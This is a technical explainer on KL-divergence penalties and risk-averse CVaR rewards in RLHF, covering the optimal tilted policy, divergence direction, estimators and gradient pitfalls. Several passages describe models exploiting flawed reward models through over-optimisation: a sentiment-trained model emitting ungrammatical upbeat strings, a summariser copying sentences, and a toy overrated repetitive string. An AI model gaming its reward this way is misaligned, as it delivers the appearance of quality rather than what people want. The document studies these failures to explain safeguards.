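# KL penalties and risk-sensitive rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

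## The objective: reward, a reference model and a penalty for leaving it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Most RLHF training also subtracts a penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that grows as the language model moves away from a fixed starting point. A smaller and more recent body of work changes the reward, using a tool from finance to train the model on its worst outcomes instead of its average one.

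### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws an end marker or the response reaches a length limit.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to language. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward arrives once, when the response is complete.

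Multiplying the token probabilities gives π(y | x), the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x. The policy is therefore also a single distribution over responses, and most of the theory uses this simpler view. Engineers return to the token view to compute the penalty.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The best-known version of RLHF has three stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used them to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, hired labelers write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those responses. The resulting model already follows instructions fairly well, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, π_ref, in the third stage.

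The second stage produces a reward model, r(x, y), which reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Its training data are comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent marks on an absolute scale, whereas choosing the best of several responses worked almost as well for training. In the InstructGPT project labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yields up to 36 pairs. For a pair with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training minimises

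loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between the two rewards means a predicted 50% chance that the labeler prefers the first response, a gap of one means 73%, and a gap of two means 88%. Only gaps matter. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scale until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

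A reward model is only a rough measure of what people want. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Labelers' judgements can also be a poor guide to quality. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, it learned mostly to copy whole sentences, and labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries 96% of the time. The team suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training raises, from the true reward, the quality people actually want.

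In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model and generates responses to a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. No human looks at these responses during training, so if the policy drifts towards text that the reward model scores too highly, nothing in the reward corrects it.

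### KL divergence

The penalty needs a number for how far the policy has moved from the reference model. KL divergence supplies one. For each response, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, then average over the responses that the policy itself produces:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

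Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one plain and one cheerful. The reference model gives the plain one with probability 0.9 and the cheerful one with probability 0.1. After some training, the policy gives each with probability 0.5. The log-ratio is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 for the plain response and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.609 for the cheerful one. The policy gives each response half the time, so the KL divergence is the average of the two log-ratios, 0.511 nats.

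The cheerful response contributes the only positive term. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, explains that the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on text that the reference model considers unlikely. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. Unlike a true distance, the "KL distance", as it is often called, depends on the order of the distributions. Swapping them in the example gives 0.368 nats instead of 0.511. RLHF usually uses the version that samples from the policy, often called reverse KL.

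### The standard objective

Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts x from a training set and responses y from the policy. The second is the policy's divergence from the reference model, averaged over the same prompts. The KL coefficient β is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence. Since a unit of reward corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of winning a comparison, β effectively sets how much predicted human preference must improve to offset each nat of divergence.

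To see the penalty's effect in the two-response example, suppose the plain response has a reward of 0 and the cheerful one has a reward of 1.

| Policy | Divergence (nats) | Average reward | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Half plain, half cheerful | 0.511 | 0.5 | 0.449 | −0.011 |
| Always cheerful | 2.303 | 1.0 | 0.770 | −1.303 |

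Of these three policies, the fully cheerful one is best at the lower β, and the unchanged reference model is best at the higher β. Real policies can fall anywhere between those two, and an exact formula gives the best policy for any β.

The objective has a second form that matters for risk. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fold the penalty into the score of each response:

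G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

This is the regularised return. Its average over the policy's responses equals the standard objective. In the half-and-half row at β = 0.1, the plain response has G = 0.059 and the cheerful one has G = 0.839, and their mean is the 0.449 in the table. The plain response gains a little from the penalty term because the policy produces it less often than the reference model does. The penalty term can therefore raise the return of a single response, but its average over the policy's responses never raises the objective.

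### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty came to language models from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated wandered, and 63% of their notes were in excessively repeated passages. The researchers then wrote a reward based on textbook rules of melody, such as staying in key and resolving large leaps. Because they did not think the rules fully described a good tune, they also kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised KL divergence from it. They borrowed the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying near a prior policy.

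Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners rated the new melodies well above the old ones. A comparison network trained on the rules alone lost nearly everything it had learned from real songs. The frozen copy assigned the notes it chose an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for a random pick among the 38 available actions.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 and to rewards learned from human choices. They gave three reasons for using it. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, it also supplied part of the goal, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a model trained to maximize a sentiment classifier's score produced ungrammatical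 strings of upbeat words, which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive.

A bug in the same project accidentally separated the effects of the two terms. A code change reversed the sign of the reward and also a sign in the penalty, so training rewarded the lowest-rated text while still keeping the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not prevent the explicit content.

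Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference and kept two of the three reasons: variety, and staying near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues then used the penalty in InstructGPT to limit over-optimisation, where proxy reward rises but true reward falls. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and the method became widely used. The penalty alone did not stop the model from getting worse on some standard language tests, so the main InstructGPT models also had a separate training term that rewarded them for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

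As of 2026, Lambert still counts the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF, but he reports in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for training models on reasoning problems or tool use have dropped it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Many of these recipes take their reward from a program that checks the answer, which is much less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model. The case for the penalty is strongest where the reward is a learned estimate of human judgement.

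### What an average hides

Both terms of the standard objective are averages, and an average can look healthy while a few responses are terrible. Take two policies that each produce ten equally likely responses to a prompt, with these rewards:

- Policy A: −10, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7
- Policy B: 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4

Policy A averages 3.5 and Policy B averages 3, so training on the average favours A, whose nine decent responses outweigh the one that scores −10. Chaudhary and colleagues raise this objection against earlier safety methods, which kept the expected harmfulness of a model's output below a limit, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Whether that matters depends on the use. Liu and colleagues write that even a small chance of severe harm may be unacceptable in medical advice and legal assistance, while too much caution in casual conversation and creative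 writing makes a model less helpful or less varied.

A risk-neutral criterion ranks policies by their average alone, which favors A. A risk-averse criterion gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so it can favor a policy with a lower average if that policy's worst case is milder. A risk-seeking criterion gives extra weight to good outcomes. It might be based on the best two responses of each policy, 7 and 7 against 4 and 4, which would favor A by a wider margin than the average does.

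Most risk-averse work on RLHF uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, where α is the risk level.

| Risk level α | Responses averaged | CVaR of Policy A | CVaR of Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Worst one | −10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | Worst two | −4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Worst five | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | All ten | 3.5 | 3 |

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean and A scores higher. B scores slightly higher at α = 0.8, with 2.75 against 2.63, and stays ahead at α = 0.5 and below, so even mild risk aversion reverses the choice in this example. The ten rewards are known here, but in training an algorithm has to estimate the tail from the responses it samples, and at small α few of those responses fall in the tail.

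Replacing the average with CVaR can affect the penalty as well as the reward term. If CVaR is applied to the regularised return G, a response can fall into the worst tenth because its reward is low, or because the policy has made it far more probable than the reference model did. This leaves the questions of how the KL penalty affects a model's outputs, including the bad ones it does not prevent, and what changes, in the mathematics and in experiments, when the reward term becomes sensitive to risk while the penalty stays in place.

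## Why the KL term keeps generations close to the reference model

For each prompt, exactly one policy maximises the standard objective, and a short formula gives it. Take the reference model's probability for every response, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible responses:

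Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

This reweighting is called an exponential tilt. Training only approximates π*, but the formula shows which policy the objective favors and which features of the reference model that policy keeps.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a derivation that needs no calculus. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is the average regularised return:

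Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · Σ_y π(y) · log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The sum now looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the product in the denominator. That product is not yet a probability distribution, because it sums to Z instead of 1. Dividing it by Z turns it into π* and leaves a separate term:

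β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so the policy affects only the second term. The divergence in that term is zero for π* and positive for every other policy. The objective's maximum is therefore β · log Z, and only π* reaches it.

The same line shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to study what models lose in training. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the gradient of the objective is −β times the gradient of KL(π ‖ π*), so gradient ascent on the objective is equivalent to gradient descent on the divergence from the tilted policy.

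We can check this with the earlier example, in which the plain response has reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and the cheerful response has reference probability 0.1 and reward 1. At β = 1, Z is 0.9 + 0.1 · e = 1.172, so the best policy gives the cheerful response 23.2% of the time. Its objective value is log 1.172 = 0.159, compared with 0.100 for the unchanged reference model. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the cheerful response 99.96% of the time, and a policy that always gives it scores less than 0.0001 below the maximum objective value.

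Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the formula with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. If one response had a higher regularised return than another, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the objective. At the optimum no such shift can help, so the penalty exactly cancels the differences in reward and every response has the same regularised return, β · log Z.

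The reward model's arbitrary zero point does not affect π*, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory in the 2000s, and writes that the language-model literature "largely rediscovered" it.

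Knowing the formula does not make π* easy to sample from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. RLHF gets round this by sampling responses and adjusting the policy a little at a time. Rafailov and colleagues found another way. They solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

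The term with Z cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining log-ratios into the loss that normally trains a reward model, which lets them train the policy directly on preference pairs. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, and in theory it targets the same tilted policy.

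### Four responses at three prices

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. One of them is a repetitive string that the reference model almost never produces and the reward model badly overrates.

| | Reward | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 1 | 60.0% | 53.9% | 40.8% | 10.4% |
| Very good reply | 2 | 29.9% | 44.3% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| Insult | −3 | 10.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
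| Repetitive string | 5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 51.5% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 3.13 |
| Mean reward | | 0.90 | 1.42 | 1.70 | 3.44 |

For β = 1, the products of reference probability and exponentiated reward are 1.631, 2.209, 0.005 and 0.148. They sum to Z = 3.994, and dividing each by Z gives the percentages in that column.

The tilt does roughly what a developer would want down to β = 1, where insults almost disappear, the very good reply becomes the most common one, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.31 nats. Halving β to 0.5 doubles the mean reward, but nearly all of the gain comes from the string. If people would rate the string as low as the insult, the true mean reward would be 1.37 at β = 2, 1.40 at β = 1 and −0.68 at β = 0.5.

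GX-Chen and colleagues give a formula for the point at which one response overtakes another. Two responses are equally likely under π* when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · [ log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) ]

The very good reply becomes more likely than the ordinary one when β falls below 1.44. The string becomes more likely than the very good reply when β falls below 0.53, so β = 0.5 is just below the second threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs, including two high-reward groups. One group had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about seven times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.132, and in training the preferred group changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

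They conclude that β controls the tradeoff between higher reward and higher likelihood under the reference model. It does not distinguish an unlikely, high-scoring response that is brilliant from one that exploits an error in the reward model. The string in the table would receive the same treatment as an equally unlikely, brilliant answer with the same score.

### Which features of the reference model survive

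Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β )

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer started out 15 times as likely as another with the same reward, and it was still 15 times as likely after training.

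With a KL penalty, training can change the total probability of all the responses at a given reward level, but the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. This preserves much of the model's fluency. Many wordings receive nearly the same reward, and what the reference model has learned about grammar, idiom and spelling consists largely of differences in probability between such wordings. If the reference model makes "she has gone home" a million times as likely as "she have gone home", and the two earn the same reward, the odds remain a million to one. The reward model does not have to score grammar, which is why the penalty could keep the text coherent in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues.

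The strength of this protection depends on β. Odds of a million to one correspond to 13.8 nats, so a reward advantage of 13.8 · β is enough to offset the ungrammatical sentence's larger penalty. At β = 0.1 that is 1.38 units of reward, a gap at which the reward model predicts that a labeler would choose the ungrammatical sentence 80% of the time. The KL term therefore protects only weakly against a single error that the reward model happens to favor. It protects much better against thoroughly garbled text, because the penalty grows with each improbable token while the reward is given only once. Twenty tokens that are each 100 times less likely than a normal alternative add up to 92 nats. At β = 0.1 the garbled text would need a reward advantage of 9.2 units, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 99.99%.

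The optimal policy has the same form one token at a time. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) write the probability of each next token as the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on how well continuations from that token tend to score. When the choice of token doesn't affect the eventual reward, the factor is 1 and the policy keeps the reference model's probabilities.

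A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any reward factor gives zero. Giving such a response any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. Zhao adds that neural language models usually assign every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, although the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ would need a reward about 69 · β higher to become as likely as one that the reference model produces nearly every time.

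A limit also applies to responses that start above zero. Suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The exponential in the numerator is then at most exp(r_max/β), and Z, as an average of such exponentials, is at least exp(r_min/β). So

π*(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min) / β )

The rewards in the table span 8 units, which gives a limit of 55 at β = 2, about 3,000 at β = 1 and almost 9 million at β = 0.5. The string's probability actually rises by factors of only 6.6, 37 and 515, because most of the reference model's replies score well above the minimum and make Z larger. The limit is useful only when β is not small compared with the range of rewards.

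By the same argument, no response becomes less likely by more than that factor, so the insult in the table still has a probability of 0.12% at β = 1, down from 10%. Responses with the same reward keep their relative odds from the reference model, which preserves its good grammar but also any faults that the reward model does not detect.

How much variety the optimal policy keeps under a KL penalty depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the optimal policy cannot collapse onto a few options if the reference model gives every option some probability, because the optimal policy then does too. Those probabilities are indeed positive, but they can be too small to matter in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by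 only 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the optimal policy makes the better response e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor above 10⁴³.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Reverse KL, the usual penalty, averages over the policy's own responses, so it heavily penalizes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. A response that the policy has stopped producing drops out of the average and affects the penalty only indirectly, because the remaining responses must become more likely for the probabilities to sum to one.

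Take a reference model that splits its probability almost evenly between two good answers, A and B, and gives a piece of nonsense one chance in a million. Two altered policies cost very different amounts, depending on the order of the distributions:

| Policy | KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual penalty | KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Half nonsense, a quarter each of A and B | 6.21 nats | 0.69 nats |
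| Always A | 0.69 nats | infinite |

With the usual order, the penalty for producing nonsense half the time is nine times the penalty for abandoning a good answer. More generally, if a policy keeps only some of the reference model's responses, in their original proportions, its penalty is the logarithm of one over the share of the probability it keeps. The penalty is 0.69 nats for keeping half and 2.3 nats for keeping a tenth. Removing bad responses can therefore also carry a small penalty. In the four-response example, it would be only 0.105 nats for a policy that never insulted anyone and otherwise copied the reference model.

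If the penalty used the opposite order, called forward KL, the best policy would have a different shape. GX-Chen and colleagues derive it as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Applied to the four responses at β = 1, this formula gives the repetitive string 73.8% of the probability, compared with 3.7% under the usual penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it hardly registers what the policy does with text that the reference model would not write. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the policy can even move probability to responses that the reference model considers impossible, if these earn more than anything it does consider possible.

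Forward KL preserves alternatives better than the usual penalty. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between two strategies and one earns a higher reward. Under the usual penalty, a reward gap of 4.6 · β gives the better strategy 99% of the probability. Under a forward penalty, the gap has to be about ten times as large. That gap is still finite, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) bounds it above by 50 · β in this case.

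Researchers disagree about whether reverse KL, the usual direction, itself causes a loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the traditional view that reverse KL is "mode-seeking": it settles on one cluster of good answers and ignores the others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to reproduce both peaks, so the result depends on whether the tilted policy has two peaks in the first place. The four-response example supports them, since at β = 1 both decent replies keep substantial probability under reverse KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to the reward term, because maximising an average always favours the top-scoring outcome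 and the KL term only counteracts this. These arguments concern the optimum, however, and a training run can lose variety before reaching it.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared reverse and forward KL directly when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Reverse KL, the usual order, worked better, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than is useful for mathematics. This result comes from one small model on one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about open-ended writing, where more randomness could be welcome.

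### The reference model as a prior

Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward produces only the top-scoring response, or only the responses that tie for first place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it, because only top-scoring responses maximize the objective.

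With the penalty, they argue, the problem becomes one of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule takes a prior, which is how plausible each possibility was beforehand, multiplies it by how well each possibility fits the new evidence, and rescales. The tilt has the same structure, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the updated belief, or posterior. β sets how much weight the evidence gets. At a high β, even a large difference in reward moves the prior only slightly, while at a low β a small difference can overwhelm it.

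We can sample from π* exactly, without any training, by filtering responses from the reference model. We first subtract the highest reward from every reward, which leaves the optimum unchanged and puts every exponential between 0 and 1. We then draw responses and keep each one with a probability equal to its exponential. In the four-response example at β = 1, we keep the string every time, the very good reply 5% of the time, the ordinary reply 1.8% and the insult 0.03%. This method discards most draws, keeping about 2.7% of them at β = 1 and only 0.19% at β = 0.5.

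Korbak and colleagues treat filtering of this kind and RLHF as two ways of approximating a posterior. Filtering generates samples from the posterior, while RLHF adjusts the network's weights to bring its output distribution close to it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents, whose weights users cannot adjust.

The Bayesian view is useful because it separates choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the target in training. The string at β = 0.5 results from a wrong target. A perfect training algorithm would produce it 51.5% of the time, and one that stopped halfway would do less harm.

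Korbak and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They observe that reward maximisation without a KL term makes language models degenerate, while a method that matches a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results. This is good evidence that the KL term is essential. The reward remains just as important because it determines where the target distribution lies. They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β.

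The posterior describes the end point of training, but actual runs may stop well before it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the Bayesian reading, notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a given divergence. In practice, then, generations stay close to the reference model partly because training starts there and stops before the policy has moved far. The penalty matters more in long runs, where early stopping no longer limits the divergence.

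Another, more basic objection to treating the policy as a posterior is that someone who asks for a translation or a diagnosis usually wants the best answer, not a random draw from a range of good ones. On this view, a good policy should concentrate on the top response. A developer who wants ten different drafts can include variety in the reward, and it is not obvious why the reference model should determine how varied the drafts are.

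In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a full distribution over responses. A model that keeps one can indicate how uncertain it is, which matters in high-stakes uses. The single most probable output is also often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution do better, for instance by sampling many solutions to a problem and taking the most common answer. Both reasons show that a spread of responses is useful, but not that the reference model supplies the right spread.

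A better reason to stay close to the reference model is that the reward may be wrong. If the reward could be trusted completely, a very low β would be reasonable. But in the four-response example, the repetitive string has the highest score, and the policy is kept from generating it often mainly because the reference model gives such text a probability of one in a thousand.

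## How the penalty is computed during training

A training run works from a batch of sampled responses, often a few hundred at a time, so it has to estimate the divergence instead of summing over every response the policy could give. The estimate starts from a property of logarithms. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

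log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] = Σ_t log [ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it.

### One response, token by token

Suppose a user asks how a concert was, and the policy replies "It was superb". The log-probabilities below are invented, β is 0.1, and the reward model scores the reply 1.5.

| Token | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Log-ratio | Reward after penalty |
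|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| was | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| superb | −1.2 | −3.5 | 2.3 | −0.23 |
| End marker | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 1.51 |
| Whole reply | −2.3 | −4.6 | 2.3 | 1.27 |

The policy is about ten times as likely as the reference model to produce "superb" at that point, and this one word accounts for the whole penalty because the other three terms cancel. The reward model scores only complete replies, so its 1.5 is added at the end marker. The regularised return G is the total, 1.27. Brown and colleagues note that treating the reply as one action or as a series of token choices gives the same objective, provided that later rewards count in full.

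A token cannot affect the penalty terms before it, so its credit is the sum of its own row and the rows below. The credit is 1.29 for "was" and 1.51 for the end marker. For "It", the credit is the full 1.27, which includes the penalty for a word two places later.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives code for the calculation. The policy generates a response, then the policy and the reference model each process the finished text once. The program takes the log-probabilities each model assigned to the response's tokens, adds them up for each model, and subtracts one total from the other. The reference model never generates anything, but it takes up memory and adds a pass over every response.

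### Estimating the divergence from samples

The average log-ratio over many sampled responses approaches the true divergence, but an estimate from a small sample can be far off. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that the estimate can even be negative, although the divergence never is.

In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) compared this estimator with two alternatives, and his labels k1, k2 and k3 are now standard. Here ρ is the reference probability of a sample divided by its policy probability. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions whose true divergence he knew. The table gives the bias (average error) and standard deviation of a single-sample estimate, both as multiples of the true divergence.

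| Estimator | Formula | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | ½ (log ρ)² | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k1 is the plain log-ratio. At the smaller divergence, getting its standard error down to 10% of the true value takes 40,000 samples, against about 200 for k3. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1, which leaves the average unchanged because ρ averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples. The addition tends to be high when k1 is low, so the two errors partly cancel, and the result is never negative.

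The word after "It was" shows the same pattern. Suppose the policy has raised the probability of "superb" from 3% to 30% and left the relative odds of the other words unchanged. The true divergence at that position is 0.46 nats. k1 gives 2.30 when the sampler draws "superb" and −0.33 when it draws anything else. k3 gives 1.40 and 0.06 in the same two cases. Both average 0.46, but k3 has about half the standard deviation of k1. k2 averages 0.83, which is far too high.

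k3 has a weakness of its own. If the policy gives a token a log-probability of −8 and the reference model gives it −1, ρ is almost 1,100 and so is k3. The policy would draw such a token only about once in 3,000 times, but that one draw could dominate a batch. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that the exponential in k3 magnified instability when training diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. k2 stayed smooth.

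All three estimators use only the probability of the sampled token, although both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) used all of these probabilities to calculate the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position while training an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model. In the example, this would give 0.46 whichever word was sampled. The estimate still varies between responses because the earlier tokens are sampled. The paper reports negligible extra computation, but storing a full distribution for every position takes a lot of memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) therefore calculates the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and uses a sample for the rest.

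### In the reward or in the loss

Training code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT's did, so that the algorithm makes heavily penalised responses less likely. It can also add the estimate to the loss as a separate term and differentiate it directly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt, made the second approach popular.

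The choice matters because changing the model's weights affects the average estimate by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and placing it in the reward captures only the second. The correct gradient is the sum of both. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) attributes the error to treating the gradient of an average as the average of the gradients, which is wrong when the distribution being averaged over also changes.

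In the concert example, raising the probability of "superb" a little further increases the true divergence at a rate of 2.63 nats per unit of probability, or 0.026 nats per percentage point. The estimators give these average rates:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.63 | 0 |
| k2 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
| k3 | 1.34 | 1.29 |

k1 is correct in the reward and has no average effect at all in the loss. k2 overestimates the divergence, yet its gradient in the loss is exactly right. k3 estimates the divergence well but gives about half the correct gradient in either place, and the full 2.63 only when the code uses it in both.

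In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) proved the general results behind the second column and found the faulty versions in widely used open-source code. They showed that k3 in the loss pushes the policy along the gradient of forward KL, the divergence with the two distributions swapped. In a small problem with 100 possible outputs, training with k3 in the loss settled on the optimal policy for forward KL. This is worrying when the reward model makes mistakes, because the forward penalty let the overrated string dominate in the four-response example.

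This matters more when the policy moves further. If training had raised "superb" only from 3% to 4%, the correct rate would be 0.30 and the rate from k3 in the loss would be 0.26. Tang and Munos found the same in practice. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, k3 in the loss and a correct gradient reached similar rewards at each level of divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model started much further from its target, and k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

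Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Putting k3 in the reward led to complete or partial collapse at all four values of β. Putting k1 in the loss often made training unstable, probably because a term that averages zero still adds noise. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage over k3 in the loss for the Qwen model averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the advantage averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

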